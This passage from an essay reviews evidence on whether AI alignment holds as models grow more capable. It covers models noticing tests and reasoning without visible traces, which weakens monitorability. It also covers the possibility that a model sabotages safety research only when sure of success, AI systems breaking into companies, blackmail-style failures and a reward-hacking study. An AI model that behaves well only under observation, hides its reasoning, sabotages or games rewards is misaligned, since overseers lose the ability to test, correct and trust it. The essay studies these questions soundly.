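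OpenAI warns that more capable models notice more of the inconsistencies that reveal a test, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Researchers usually read a model's reasoning to detect whether it suspects a test, and they may lose this method. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AIs were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

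Even a perfectly realistic test might miss the behaviour that matters most. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four leading models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging safety research. But UK AISI acknowledged in its account of the work that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. Such a model would behave well in every test until it was capable enough to succeed, like the AI in Soares's story. The result is therefore good evidence about models that would act impulsively, but poor evidence about models that would wait.

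### Has any system passed the threshold?

No system in these studies had reached the point that Soares described. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. The models that broke into companies later that year did real damage to security but were far from able to threaten the world by themselves.

AI systems had still passed some thresholds that would have sounded impressive in 2022. When Byrnes wrote his review in early 2025, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. In July 2026, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and AIs have settled other major problems since. If mathematical discovery was one of the thresholds that Soares said might change his mind, these results are slight evidence against his view.

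However, Soares can reasonably reply that he was describing an AI that generalizes to fields where it has had no direct training. In mathematics and hacking, a model can easily find out whether it has succeeded, so developers can train it directly on a great many problems. Byrnes, who also worries most about AIs that develop new ideas by themselves, notes that many optimists are thinking of AIs that people still supervise at nearly every step.

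Optimism about alignment was growing before the break-ins. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026, reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his job in AI safety because he thought existing methods would be enough, argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He expected progress to stay smooth enough that no new model would gain a decisive advantage. The repairs of late 2026 are consistent with his view, but they can't show whether a later model will gain such an advantage.

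Hubinger's view falls between the two sides. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considered most current language models fairly well aligned, and thought that Claude 3 Opus's values, after full reflection, might be about as good as an average person's. He was still very worried about future models. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post about superintelligent AI, gives one reason for such worry. It argues that a character learned from human writing may not survive enormous amounts of reinforcement learning, because people don't become cleverer in anything like that way. None of the experiments described here took a well-aligned model far beyond human ability, so they don't test this objection.

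Comparisons between generations also have a flaw that better tests alone wouldn't fix. Companies improve their alignment training while also making their models more capable. When a new model behaves better, the reason may be that alignment carried over to its new abilities, as Millidge predicts, or that its developers did more to align it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give a model a fixed amount of alignment training, make it much more capable through training that rewarded only results, and then measure its capability and behavior in increasingly unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's reward-hacking study came closest to this design. The model's behavior got worse in that study, but the training tasks rewarded cheating. Repeating the experiment with tasks that can't be cheated would be a fairer test of the 2022 argument, and researchers could do this with models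 well below Soares's threshold.
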